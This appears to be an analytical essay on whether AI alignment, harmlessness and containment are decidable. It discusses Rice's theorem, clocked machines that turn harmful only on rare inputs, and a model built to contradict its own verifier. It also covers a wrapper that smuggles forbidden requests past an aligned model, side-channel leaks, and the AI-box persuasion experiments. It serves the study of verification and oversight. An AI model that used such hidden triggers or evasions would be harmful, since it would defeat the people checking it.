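The examples are fairly convincing as evidence that these traits are syntactic. They don't even need Proposition 9 for this. If a fast chatbot is intelligent and a slow one with exactly the same answers is not, then intelligence isn't semantic, by definition. (The bus is a slightly awkward fit, because its deadline is in seconds and a Turing machine's running time is in steps. The same program could be moral on a fast computer and not on a slow one, so one has to fix the speed of the hardware first.)

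The conjectures go further, since they require a single computable time limit that every intelligent machine respects on every input. This conflicts with an argument by Bostrom, which Fox also cites, that every intelligent machine is universal. A time-bounded machine halts on every input, but a universal machine runs forever when it simulates a program that runs forever. If the conjectures and Bostrom's argument were both right, there would be no intelligent machines. The natural fix is to weaken universality. A machine that can simulate any program for as many steps as the user requests would always halt, and would be universal enough for most purposes.

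If the conjectures are true, they also rule out Fox's suggestion that, given a more precise definition of intelligence or morality, somebody might be able to prove it undecidable by showing that it meets the conditions of Theorem 8. Theorem 8 requires the semantic part of a trait to be non-empty. But the pausing trick works on every member of a time-bounded trait, so every member has a slower equivalent that lacks the trait, and the semantic part is empty.

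(There is a smaller mistake about memory. Fox claims that a trait is time-bounded if and only if it is memory-bounded. But for every k there is a machine with k states that moves back and forth between two squares, changing state each time, and halts once it has been through all of them. These machines all get by with almost no memory, but no single time limit covers them all. Luckily, Proposition 9 applies to memory directly, so nothing else depends on this claim.)

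### The secret on the tape

Fox calls a machine contained if it never outputs classified information and never leaks any while computing its output. Classified information is anything that people would not want other agents to know because it could harm humanity. Given any contained machine M, one can build a machine N that first moves to the right of its input, writes down a classified string, erases it, and then does what M does. N computes the same function as M, but anyone who watched the tape or simulated N from its code would see the secret. So N is not contained, and containment is syntactic. Baldan and colleagues make a similar point about software in general. They list events that happen during a run without affecting its output among the properties that matter a great deal in practice but that Rice's theorem leaves out.

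Fox takes this to mean that the decidability of containment is an open question, but on the most natural reading of the example, containment is undecidable. Suppose that a contained machine must at least never write the secret on its tape. Whether a machine will ever write a given thing is essentially Turing's printing problem, which is undecidable. One can also adapt Alfonseca and colleagues' argument about harm. A machine can run p on x, using a notation in which the secret can't turn up by accident, and then, if p halts, write the secret, erase it and output something innocuous. This machine is contained if and only if p never halts on x.

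The paper's definition is vaguer than this. It also counts leaks through side channels, such as encoding a secret in the pattern of a machine's left and right moves, and one would have to specify which patterns count. But containment is undecidable under any definition on which this machine fails if it writes the secret and passes if it never reaches that step.

Fox's objection defeats the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that Rice's theorem makes superintelligence undecidable. The objection does not affect their theorem about harm, because they derived it from the halting problem and not from Rice's theorem.

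Fox suspects that containment is undecidable, citing five experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He succeeded in three of them, using only a chat interface. These results are evidence that a persuasive machine is hard to confine, but they aren't evidence about decidability, because a set containing just one machine is decidable however persuasive that machine is.

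### What counts as an output

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) disagrees that these traits are syntactic in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper accepts that structural properties such as "has at most 100 states" can be decidable, but holds that the properties relevant to alignment are the semantic ones, because safety is about what a system does and not about its source code. If so, Rice's theorem applies and every non-trivial alignment property is undecidable.

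The reason given for this premise is inadequate because what a system does includes more than its final outputs. A bus that brakes too late and a machine that exposes a secret have both done something wrong, but neither fault shows up in the function from inputs to final outputs.

Whether a trait is semantic or syntactic, however, depends partly on how the machine is modelled, including what counts as output. If somebody can read a machine's tape while it runs, it would be reasonable to count everything that appears there as output. "Never exposes the secret" then depends only on outputs, which makes it a semantic trait. It is undecidable under either model, so calling it syntactic doesn't make it any easier to check.

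People will want machines to have several traits at once. Fox imagines a finite list of everything that people want from intelligent machines, and calls the task of ensuring that machines satisfy it "the hard problem of desires". The set of machines that satisfy the list is itself a trait. If every trait on the list is semantic, the combined trait is semantic too, and therefore undecidable unless it is trivial. If the list requires at least one time-bounded trait, and some machine meets all the requirements, the combined trait is time-bounded and therefore syntactic.

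A combination of required traits can be semantic even when one of them is syntactic, contrary to what Fox claims in a footnote. For example, "doubles every number or has seven states" is syntactic, because a seven-state machine that doesn't double loses this trait when given an unused eighth state. But the machines that have this trait and also double every number are just the doubling machines. Doubling every number is a semantic trait, so Rice's theorem still applies to the combination.

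Fox's main conclusion is that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether traits like these are decidable, so it is "not necessarily the case" that deciding them is logically impossible. This does not imply that they *are* decidable. In the closing discussion, however, Fox makes the stronger claim that "no version of Rice's theorem" can rule out deciding which machines satisfy the whole list. This doesn't follow from the list being syntactic, because some versions of the theorem also cover non-semantic traits. In *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, Moyen and Simonsen (2019) prove a generalisation that they apply to the time and memory a program uses.

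## Whether a time limit makes traits decidable

If every intelligent or moral machine keeps to a time limit, as Fox conjectures, then Rice's theorem does not apply to these traits, and they might still be decidable. One reason for hope is that the proof of Rice's theorem uses a program whose first line may never finish, and no such program can keep to a time limit. Anybody can also find out whether a time-limited machine does harm on a given input by running it until it finishes. But there are infinitely many inputs, so nobody can check them all this way.

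### The clocked machine

Take any Turing machine T, started on a blank tape, and build a machine M that works as follows on an input of length n:

- Run T for n steps.
- If T has halted by then, give a harmful output.
- Otherwise, give a harmless output.

M always finishes quickly. With a spare tape for T's work, it can run one step of T for each input symbol it reads, so it needs n steps and a few more for the output. But M is harmless on every input if and only if T never halts. For example, if T halts after 1,000 steps, M is harmless on inputs of up to 999 symbols and harmful on all longer ones. Building M from T is mechanical, so a procedure that decided whether machines like M are ever harmful would also decide the halting problem.

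"Never harmful" is therefore undecidable even for machines guaranteed to be fast. It isn't semi-decidable either, because a procedure that confirmed that M is never harmful would also confirm that T never halts.

This is a standard trick. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) uses a machine that reads its input only to count T's steps, and loops forever if T halts before the input runs out. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo prove the related fact that, for any fixed Turing machine, a two-tape machine can check in linear time whether a text is a valid record of one of the fixed machine's computations. So one could build a fast machine that does harm only when its input is a complete record of T halting. This machine is harmless if T never halts, because no such record exists. If T does halt, there is exactly one such record, and testers would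 be very unlikely to come across it by chance.

### Traits with a fixed time limit

A similar construction works for almost any time-bounded trait, whatever else the trait requires. Given a machine G with the trait, the new machine first runs T for n steps. It then loops forever if T has halted and does what G does if it hasn't.

If T halts, the new machine runs forever on every long enough input, so it breaks any time limit and lacks the trait. If T never halts, the new machine gives the same outputs as G, but about 2n steps later (n to run T and n to return to the start of the input). So if G would keep the trait with these extra steps, the trait is undecidable, and not even semi-decidable.

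This is a mild condition. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the delay for an input of a thousand symbols is two microseconds, and nobody would call Fox's autonomous bus immoral for a delay that short. If Fox's conjectures are true, Rice's theorem does not apply to intelligence and morality, but both traits are still undecidable as long as at least one intelligent machine would stay intelligent, and one moral machine would stay moral, despite the delay.

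The conjecture requires a time limit for inputs of every length. A machine that answers every question shorter than an encyclopaedia, and hangs on longer ones, could reasonably be called intelligent, since people can't cope with questions of unlimited length either, but this view contradicts the conjecture. If only inputs up to some fixed length matter, there are finitely many of them, and the construction no longer applies.

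A time limit can make a trait decidable if it is too short for the counting. The simplest time-bounded trait is finishing within t(n) steps on every input of length n. For machines with several tapes, Gajser proves that this trait is decidable if and only if t(n) is less than n + 1 for some n. For example, a machine that keeps to a limit of five steps never reads past the fifth symbol, so its behaviour on inputs of up to five symbols determines its behaviour on all longer ones.

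The trait is decidable for slightly more time limits if the machine has only one tape. To count its steps while running T, the machine has to keep moving back and forth between the two tasks. In Gajser's construction it sweeps across the whole tape and crosses out a fixed share of the remaining marks on each sweep, which takes time proportional to n log n. The trait is undecidable for any limit that grows at least this fast and is never below n + 1, but decidable for reasonable limits that grow more slowly. For a limit of 100n + 1 steps, for example, *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* (2013) shows that checking sufficiently small inputs is enough. But a one-tape machine this fast can only recognise patterns that a finite automaton could also recognise, so these limits make the trait decidable by removing most of the machine's computing power. A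 machine that anyone would call intelligent is unlikely to be this restricted.

A programmer can enforce a time limit with a timer, without deciding whether the program is fast. "Finishes within n² + 1 steps" is undecidable, but "has a timer in this standard form that stops it after n² + 1 steps" is decidable by reading the program. The second trait is also time-bounded, but the construction doesn't apply to it because the altered machine, with T's steps at the front, would no longer have the standard form. Adding a timer to M doesn't change its outputs, so "never harmful" is still undecidable among machines with timers.

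### Growth rates

Computer scientists usually measure a program's speed by how fast its running time grows with the length of the input. A program runs in polynomial time, for example, if its running time is at most proportional to some fixed power of that length. *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (Asperti, 2008) extends Rice's theorem to traits of this kind. A *complexity clique* is a set of programs such that, if a program is in the set, so is every other program that has the same input-output behaviour and whose running time grows at the same rate, up to a constant factor. The programs that sort lists correctly in polynomial time form a complexity clique, and so do the programs with any given semantic trait.

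Asperti proves, under weak assumptions about how one measures cost, that every decidable clique is trivial and every semi-decidable clique is a semantic trait.

The result about decidable cliques was more or less implicit in the proof of Rice's theorem. That proof uses a program Q that runs p on x and then behaves like r. If p halts on x, the first step delays Q by the same amount on every input, because p and x are fixed, and a constant delay doesn't change the growth rate. Q therefore has the same outputs as r and a similar running time, so it belongs to every clique that r belongs to.

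Running in polynomial time is a non-trivial clique, so it is undecidable. Every polynomial-time program has an equivalent that wastes an exponential amount of time, so the trait is neither semantic nor semi-decidable. The clocked machine gives the same result if it wastes 2ⁿ steps when T has halted and stops at once when T hasn't. Emanuele Viola proved a stronger result in reply to *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*, a question on a forum for theoretical computer scientists. No procedure can decide whether a machine's running time grows no faster than nᵏ, even if the machine is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. The clocked machine works here too if it wastes nᵏ⁺¹ steps instead of 2ⁿ.

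Asperti's theorem doesn't cover Fox's time-bounded traits. A clique that includes a program must also include every equivalent program whose running time grows at the same rate, even one a million times slower. Some of these will exceed a fixed time limit, so the programs that keep to the limit don't form a clique. The proof fails for the same reason. Q's delay is constant but lasts as long as p takes to halt, which may be far longer than the limit. The clocked machine avoids this problem by giving up on T after n steps.

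Moyen and Simonsen treat theorems like Rice's and Asperti's as statements about ways of grouping programs. Rice's theorem groups programs that have the same outputs, and Asperti's groups those that also have similar computational complexity. Under each theorem, a non-trivial trait is undecidable if it never splits a group, meaning that no group contains both programs with the trait and programs without it. Smaller groups make the theorem stronger because fewer traits split them. But the groups can't be arbitrarily small. If every program had its own group, no trait would split a group, and even "has seven states" would have to be undecidable, although it can be checked by counting the states.

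*A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) gives two sufficient conditions for a theorem of this kind. First, there must be a mechanical way to build a fixed input into a program, even an input that another program has to calculate, so that the resulting program is in the expected group. Second, there must be an interpreter that can run any program without changing its group. Under these conditions, Moyen and Simonsen's theorem about traits that include every program for one function and none for another also holds when groups replace functions, however the trait splits the remaining programs.

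To see why, suppose a trait contains every program in the same group as r and none in the same group as s, and some procedure decides it. By a version of Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, uses the procedure to check whether it has the trait, and then behaves like s if it does and like r if it doesn't, so the procedure is wrong in either case. The interpreter is necessary because the program has to run r or s without affecting the growth rate. One-tape machines have such an interpreter for running time, but machines with several tapes seem not to.

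One example is the trait of sorting lists in time proportional to n log n. Merge sort has this trait, and so does every program in its group, since they all have the same outputs and growth rate. Insertion sort takes time proportional to n², so no program in its group has the trait. The trait is therefore undecidable. Moyen and Simonsen had relied on a more abstract condition on the groups, and Baldan and colleagues show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

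### False alarms

Because this theorem allows a trait to split some groups, it also applies to the mistakes of sound verifiers. Baldan and colleagues consider a sound verifier for programs that output zero on at least one input, and assume it always gives an answer. Because it is sound, it must reject every program that never outputs zero, including every program that always outputs one. The set of rejected programs is therefore decidable and contains a whole group, so by the theorem it can't miss another whole group. This means that for every computable function, the verifier rejects at least one program that computes it. It therefore rejects at least one program that always outputs zero, which is a mistake.

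Likewise, a sound checker for harmlessness that always answers blocks at least one program that ignores its input and prints "hello". It blocks infinitely many harmless programs, because if there were only finitely many, adding them to the checker as exceptions would make it perfect, which is impossible. Program analysts call the set of blocked programs a decidable *over-approximation* of the harmful ones, and the harmless programs in it *false positives*.

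If the checker rejects a program, the programmer may still be able to rewrite it in a form that the checker accepts. Suppose that a simple procedure can tell, for any given input and output, whether the output would be harmful. Anyone can then end a program with a line that replaces each harmful output with a blank, much like the filter that Melo and colleagues describe. A checker that approves exactly the programs with this last line is sound and always answers. It wrongly rejects infinitely many programs, but it approves at least one program for every harmless function, because the last line never changes the output of a harmless program.

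### Finite tests

The trait "answers these thousand questions correctly within an hour each" is decidable. The procedure is to put the questions to the machine, stop it after an hour on each one, and mark the answers. This takes a thousand hours at most, or just under six weeks, even if the machine would otherwise have run forever. The clocked machine is no obstacle, because what a machine does on inputs longer than the longest question can't affect whether it has the trait. (Nor is the trait time-bounded in Fox's sense, since it sets no limit for any other input.)

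A test of a thousand questions leaves nearly all possible inputs unchecked. A program can pass by storing the answers and still fail every other question. If the longest question has 500 symbols and T halts after 501 steps, the clocked machine M does no harm during the test but does harm on every longer input.

Testing longer inputs wouldn't solve this in general. No computable rule can give, for every clocked machine, an input length at which testing can safely stop, because such a rule would decide whether T halts. Even very small machines can require very long inputs. If T is the five-state busy beaver, M is harmless on every input of up to 47 million symbols.

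Testing can still provide good evidence of a weaker kind. If the thousand questions are a random sample of those the machine will face, and the machine answers them all correctly, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such questions. But a machine that does harm only when it reads the record of T halting would pass almost any random test.

In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) works out exactly how much more can be decided by reading a program as well as running it, for classes of programs that always halt, such as programs in a language that only allows polynomial-time computations. Besides traits that finitely many outputs can settle, some odd semantic traits turn out to be decidable. If the programs in the class are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one such trait is "for every n, one of the first n programs gives the same outputs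 on the first n inputs". No finite list of outputs can establish that a machine has this trait, because a later output could still rule it out. But checking program number 500 only requires looking at values of n below 500, because from then on the program is itself among the first n and the condition holds automatically.

Every decidable semantic trait in these classes is a combination of finite tests and conditions like this one. In such conditions, the program's text helps only by giving an upper limit on the program's number, which is roughly a limit on its length. Hoyrup proves that this is true in general. Suppose a procedure confirms a semantic trait by reading programs. Someone who can only run a machine, but knows that its number is at most 500, can apply the procedure to the first 500 programs and discard any whose output differs from the machine's. Once the procedure has confirmed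 the trait for all the programs that remain, the machine must have it too. No one can confirm "never harmful" in this way, with or without the text, because the clocked machines are among the programs that always halt.

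## Verifying one machine instead of every machine

The impossibility results so far concern procedures that must work for every machine in some infinite class, but developers only need to verify the machines they use. A developer who cannot verify a clocked machine can build something else. In a 2019 book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar point about controlling intelligent machines. In a passage that Fox quotes, Russell wrote that "we would be toast" if the task were to take some highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it, but that fortunately this is not the task.

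### Designed machines and found ones

Choosing the machine helps for two reasons. First, undecidability theorems don't apply to a single machine. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Second, designers usually know why their program should work, and can often turn that knowledge into a proof. They can also write the program to make the proof easier, as specialists in formal verification do.

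Fox doubts that modern AI developers are designers in this sense. They choose a neural network's architecture and its training data, but an automatic procedure sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and nobody understands the result very well. Fox also mentions a suggested trade-off between how accurate a model is and how easily people can interpret it. If the trade-off is real, people may understand the powerful machines of the future no better than they would understand machines from outer space.

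Russell would probably agree, since he warns in the same passage that similar arguments apply to any method of building AI that guarantees people won't understand how it works. But the comparison with outer space is a bit exaggerated. Developers have every weight of a trained network, can run copies of it on any input, and can train it again if they dislike the result. They still lack a designer's explanation of why it should behave well, and without one they may have no better way to verify it than searching through its possible inputs.

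### A model that consults its verifier

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the preprint by Melo and colleagues that describes the output filter. The paper assumes that a judge function J already exists, which takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if J returns true for its output on every input.

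Suppose that a verifier V takes the text of any model, always halts, and correctly returns whether the model is aligned. Melo and colleagues construct an adversarial model that behaves like some aligned model on all inputs except one. On that input it runs V on its own text and, like the contrary program in the halting proof, contradicts the result. It gives an output that J rejects if V returns "aligned", and one that J approves if V returns "misaligned".

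The adversarial model has to run V to the end, so it can only defeat a verifier that takes programs at least as slow as the verifier itself. Suppose V checks only networks that answer within a second, and does so by trying every possible input. A network that ran V on itself would take far longer than a second, so it would not be one of these networks. V can therefore be right about all of them, even though it would fail on programs in general.

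Verifying a real computer, which has finite memory, takes much more time than running it, but not much more memory. The checker can try the inputs one after another in the same memory, so it needs room only for a copy of the machine, the judge and a counter to keep track of the inputs. Melo and colleagues argue more gloomily that verifying one computer takes a much larger one, verifying that one takes a larger one still, and so on without end. But nobody has to check the checker by brute force, because it can be a short program that people prove correct in the ordinary way.

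### Proven parts

Melo and colleagues recommend starting from a finite set of models and operations already proved aligned and combining them to make new models, instead of verifying arbitrary models. A program can list all the combinations, so the set of combinations is enumerable, or equivalently, semi-decidable.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. The number is supposed to be a probability, but nothing prevents the network from outputting 1.3. If the last operation replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, the output is always between 0 and 1, whatever the rest of the network does. Halting is also easy to guarantee by design, because one layer of a network takes a fixed amount of computation, and so does any finite stack of layers.

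Alignment is harder because a combination of harmless parts may not be harmless. Melo and colleagues themselves note that a wrapper around an aligned model could translate a forbidden request into one that the model accepts, then translate the answer back. The approach therefore works only if somebody finds operations that preserve alignment and are still powerful enough to build something useful, which they leave for future work.

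The output filter avoids the problem by running J on each output before releasing it. Since the filter comes last, it doesn't matter how the model works, as long as the model always halts. Running J once per output also takes much less computation than running it on every possible output in advance, but J still has to be fast. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that output filtering is computationally intractable in some settings.

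### When halting is enough

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its other non-trivial properties decidable, including alignment. Their example is a network whose input always has L bits. It has 2^L possible inputs, so a procedure can run the network on each one and pass the results to J to determine whether the network is aligned.

This works because the network always halts, J always halts, and there are finitely many inputs. The general claim leaves out the last condition and is false without it. For example, the clocked machines always halt, but no procedure can decide which of them are never harmful.

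However, one safeguard that Melo and colleagues propose does limit the inputs. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, and since it might never do so, the software around it cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. An AI agent runs the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may have no such limit, so Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that stops the whole agent after a fixed number of steps. If the agent takes at most k steps and receives at most b bits in each, it receives at most kb bits in total, so it has finitely many possible histories and its alignment is decidable.

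An agent that receives its input bit by bit doesn't even need a fixed limit, provided it eventually stops on every infinite sequence of bits. Its possible histories form a tree that splits in two whenever a new bit arrives. No path through this tree is infinite and each point has at most two branches, so the tree is finite by König's lemma. A procedure can therefore explore all of it. A clocked machine whose T never halts doesn't meet the condition, because it keeps reading for as long as symbols arrive.

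(Another of their proposals is weaker. They suggest penalising the system for running time, so that after a while the penalty exceeds any possible reward. This guarantees halting only if the system really does maximise its score, and somebody would have to verify that first.)

A decidable question can still take far too much computation to answer. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of cases to something like 2^80. A million computers, each checking a billion cases a second, would take about 38 years to check that many. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 2^6272 possible versions.

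### What a cleverer search costs

Checking every input is the crudest method, and complexity theory studies how much other methods can improve on it. It classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the question. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Most experts doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) lists this question, known as P versus NP, among the problems that AI has not solved.

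The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Each question is a formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)", and the task is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes it true. A choice that makes the formula true is the evidence for a yes answer.

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A typical question is whether any input within certain limits leads to a forbidden output.

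This is at least as hard as 3-SAT, because a ReLU network can encode any 3-SAT formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b or c" is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which takes one ReLU unit. Another unit can add up the values of all m clauses, subtract m − 1, and output 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Inputs between 0 and 1 require some extra units. Anyone who could always tell whether the network ever outputs 1 could therefore solve 3-SAT.

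Melo and colleagues mention a better method than trying every input. For any fixed pattern of which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can check all the inputs with that pattern together. But n units can have up to 2^n patterns, so this method may also take exponential time.

Language models use transformers, in which each position in a text collects information from other positions by a mechanism called attention. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind, called unique-hard-attention transformers, in which each attention step takes information only from the position with the highest score. An ordinary transformer takes a weighted average over many positions. They consider the problem of determining whether a given transformer accepts any text, of any length. If "accepts"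 means "responds harmfully", the problem is to determine whether the transformer is ever harmful.

The problem is decidable, even though there are infinitely many texts, because every transformer of this kind is equivalent to some finite automaton. But Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory that grows at most exponentially with the length of the question, and "complete" again means that every problem in the class reduces to this one. The problem is this hard because a transformer whose size is polynomial in N can check whether a text counts correctly from 0 to 2^(2^N), a number with 309 digits when N = 10. For some transformers, the shortest text they accept is about as long as such a count, so testers who started with short texts would take impractically long to find one.

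If P equalled NP, ReLU networks could be verified in polynomial time. The transformer problem would still be outside P because it is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE provably contains problems outside P, so every EXPSPACE-complete problem must be outside P too.

Real language models have a limited context window, which makes their case easier. A harmful prompt has to fit in the window, and anyone can check a suspected one by running the model on it. The question of whether a harmful prompt exists is therefore in NP, as long as the window isn't vastly larger than the model. Finding such a prompt, or ruling one out, may still be very hard.

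Complexity classes, like undecidability theorems, describe infinite collections of questions. A complexity class describes how worst-case difficulty grows with network size, not how hard any particular network is to verify. Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable, but accepts that these results don't make every restricted system hard. Developers could try to train networks that are easy to verify, though these may perform somewhat worse.

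### A refuted hypothesis

Even if P and NP are different, an NP-complete problem might have an algorithm that takes about 2^√n steps, which is far fewer than 2^n. To argue that no such algorithm exists, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. According to ETH, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

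In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times 2 to the power of O(n log log n / √log n). This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which refutes both ETH and a stronger version called SETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm, with a proof formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports a simpler refutation from a month later.

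The new algorithms will not help anyone verify a neural network. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Computational Complexity predicts that no version of it will beat CDCL, a method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

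The refutation of ETH removes one argument that verification takes exponential time. The reduction from 3-SAT to ReLU networks needs only a number of units proportional to the length of the formula, so ETH implied that some networks with n units take at least 2^(cn) steps to verify, for some c above zero. That bound may still hold, but ETH no longer supports it. The NP-completeness and EXPSPACE-completeness results don't depend on ETH, so they are unaffected. Bergsträßer and colleagues add that under standard assumptions the transformer problem takes doubly exponential time. The new algorithms don't contradict that either, although it remains unproved.

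Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar claim about PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory. The claim is that, if P and PSPACE are different, some safety specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure even for a fixed environment. This doesn't follow, because the assumption only rules out polynomial time. Assuming ETH would have been enough, since 3-SAT is in NP and therefore in PSPACE. Without ETH, the claim needs a separate assumption that some problems in PSPACE take exponential time.

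### All finite structures

Gumbau Mezquita's main argument uses computability and doesn't depend on ETH. It is meant to show that no procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably, whether the verifier considers infinitely or finitely many situations. The argument for the infinite case uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Any theory adequate for reasoning about such an AI must contain Peano arithmetic, so the theory cannot prove some true statements about safety.

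That much is correct, but it doesn't imply that the safety of any particular AI is one of the unprovable statements. The paper also claims that first-order logic is too weak to prove safety because it cannot single out the whole numbers, and that second-order logic can single them out but has no complete proof system. But a verifier only needs axioms from which the machine's safety follows, and these don't have to single out the whole numbers. People prove programs correct in Peano arithmetic, which is usually formulated as a first-order theory, or in similar theories.

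For finitely many situations, Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as five computers and a list of which ones are connected. A *first-order sentence* makes a claim about all or some of the objects, such as "every computer is connected to at least one other". Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that the set of first-order sentences true in every finite structure is not semi-decidable, as long as the language includes at least one relation between pairs of objects.

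The proof turns a Turing machine T into a sentence. The objects are moments in time and squares on the tape, and the relations specify T's state at each moment, the position of its head and the symbol on each square. The sentence makes four claims:

- The moments and squares are in order.
- T starts in the right state with the right tape.
- Each moment follows from the one before by T's rules.
- At some moment T halts.

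If T halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If T never halts, no such structure exists, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. A procedure that could confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures could therefore confirm that T never halts, for every T that never halts, which is impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. This is meant as a reply to Melo and colleagues, but it doesn't rule out the special case their proposal relies on. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite structure is safe. The same is true of any finite set of structures, such as all configurations of computers with up to a given amount of memory. The theorem applies only if there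 is no limit on size. Gumbau Mezquita requires a guarantee for every size because an AI that modifies itself might end up in any configuration, but that concern doesn't apply to verifying a machine that stays the same.

Some software, such as a protocol for any number of computers, must work at every size. Even then, the theorem rules out only a procedure that decides every sentence, and someone may still be able to prove the particular sentence they need. For example, programmers can prove by induction that merge sort works on lists of every length, although no one could test them all.

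Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from the PSPACE result and Trakhtenbrot's theorem: no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. The example given is chess, which has about 10^44 positions on the usual board. A computer could in principle work out the best move in each, but this would take far too long. However, the theorems about the complexity of chess cover N-by-N boards for every N, so they do not rule out a shortcut for the ordinary board. Likewise, the trilemma does not rule out a short proof that one particular machine is safe.

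Completeness is usually the easiest of the three properties to give up, at least for a developer who designs a machine and its safety proof together. Giving it up is a bigger problem for a developer who trains a network first and looks for a proof afterwards, because the verifier may reject the network even if it is safe.

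## Whether a machine can predict its own behaviour

When a developer verifies a machine from outside, the result doesn't affect what the machine does. But when a machine predicts its own behaviour, making the prediction is part of that behaviour and may influence the rest. Several philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that self-prediction is impossible, or at least impossible in general.

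A machine *predicts itself* on a given input if, before acting on that input, it computes a correct statement of what it will do. The definition specifies the input because no machine can predict tomorrow's answer if that answer depends on what somebody asks tomorrow. It also matters who makes the prediction and whether the machine has access to it. An outsider can predict the machine's action and choose whether to tell the machine. If the machine makes the prediction itself, the rest of its program can use it unless the programmer has prevented this.

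### A program that defies its predictor

Suppose that a program P takes the text of any program and an input, always halts, and outputs 0 or 1 as its prediction of that program's output. Let C be a variant of the contrary program from the halting proof. C runs P on C's own text and the current input, then outputs 1 if P predicts 0, and 0 if P predicts 1, so P's prediction of C's output is always wrong.

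P is wrong about C on every input. Unlike the original contrary program, C always halts, so anyone can find out what it does by running it. P can't use this method, because C would run P, which would run C again, and neither would finish.

So no predictor that always answers is right about every program that can run it. But C is only guaranteed to make P wrong. A version of P patched to treat C as an exception would always be right about C, though it would still be wrong about some other program.

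In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) describes a human version of C, a person whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. The person isn't told the prediction but knows what information the predictor has, repeats the predictor's calculation and does something else. Keeping the prediction secret therefore doesn't help if the person can work it out. Scriven compares this to Gödel's theorem because learning more about the person makes new predictions possible but always leaves others impossible.

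In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there may be some person who can avoid being predicted by it. They deny that Scriven's stronger conclusion follows, that some person can avoid being predicted by every predictor.

A single device can defeat every predictor that has to give it the prediction. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction "green", it flashes red, and if someone enters "red", it flashes green. The box doesn't need a copy of its own program text or any information about how the predictor works.

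More computing power doesn't help a machine predict a device that does the opposite of whatever the machine announces. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) consider a predictor with unlimited information and speed that must announce 0 or 1 to such a device at a set time. If the predictor announces 0 by default, the device outputs 1. The predictor can work this out beforehand, but if it announced 1 instead, the device would output 0. An outsider who doesn't communicate with either of them can predict both correctly.

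### Predictions that allow for their own effect

Rummens and Cuypers write the problem as an equation. Let f(p) be what the machine does when it receives the prediction p. A correct prediction is a solution of p = f(p). The equation for the box with two lights is p = not-p, which has no solution. If a machine always fulfils the prediction it receives, the equation is p = p, and every prediction is correct.

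Solvable equations of this kind seem to be more common than Rummens and Cuypers think. A machine with two options, red and green, can respond to predictions in four ways: it can always choose red, always choose green, do what was predicted, or do the opposite. Only the last makes a correct prediction impossible. With ten options, about 65% of all possible response rules allow at least one correct prediction, and the share stays above 63% however many options there are. Real machines' response rules aren't chosen at random, but only a fairly specific kind of rule makes every prediction wrong.

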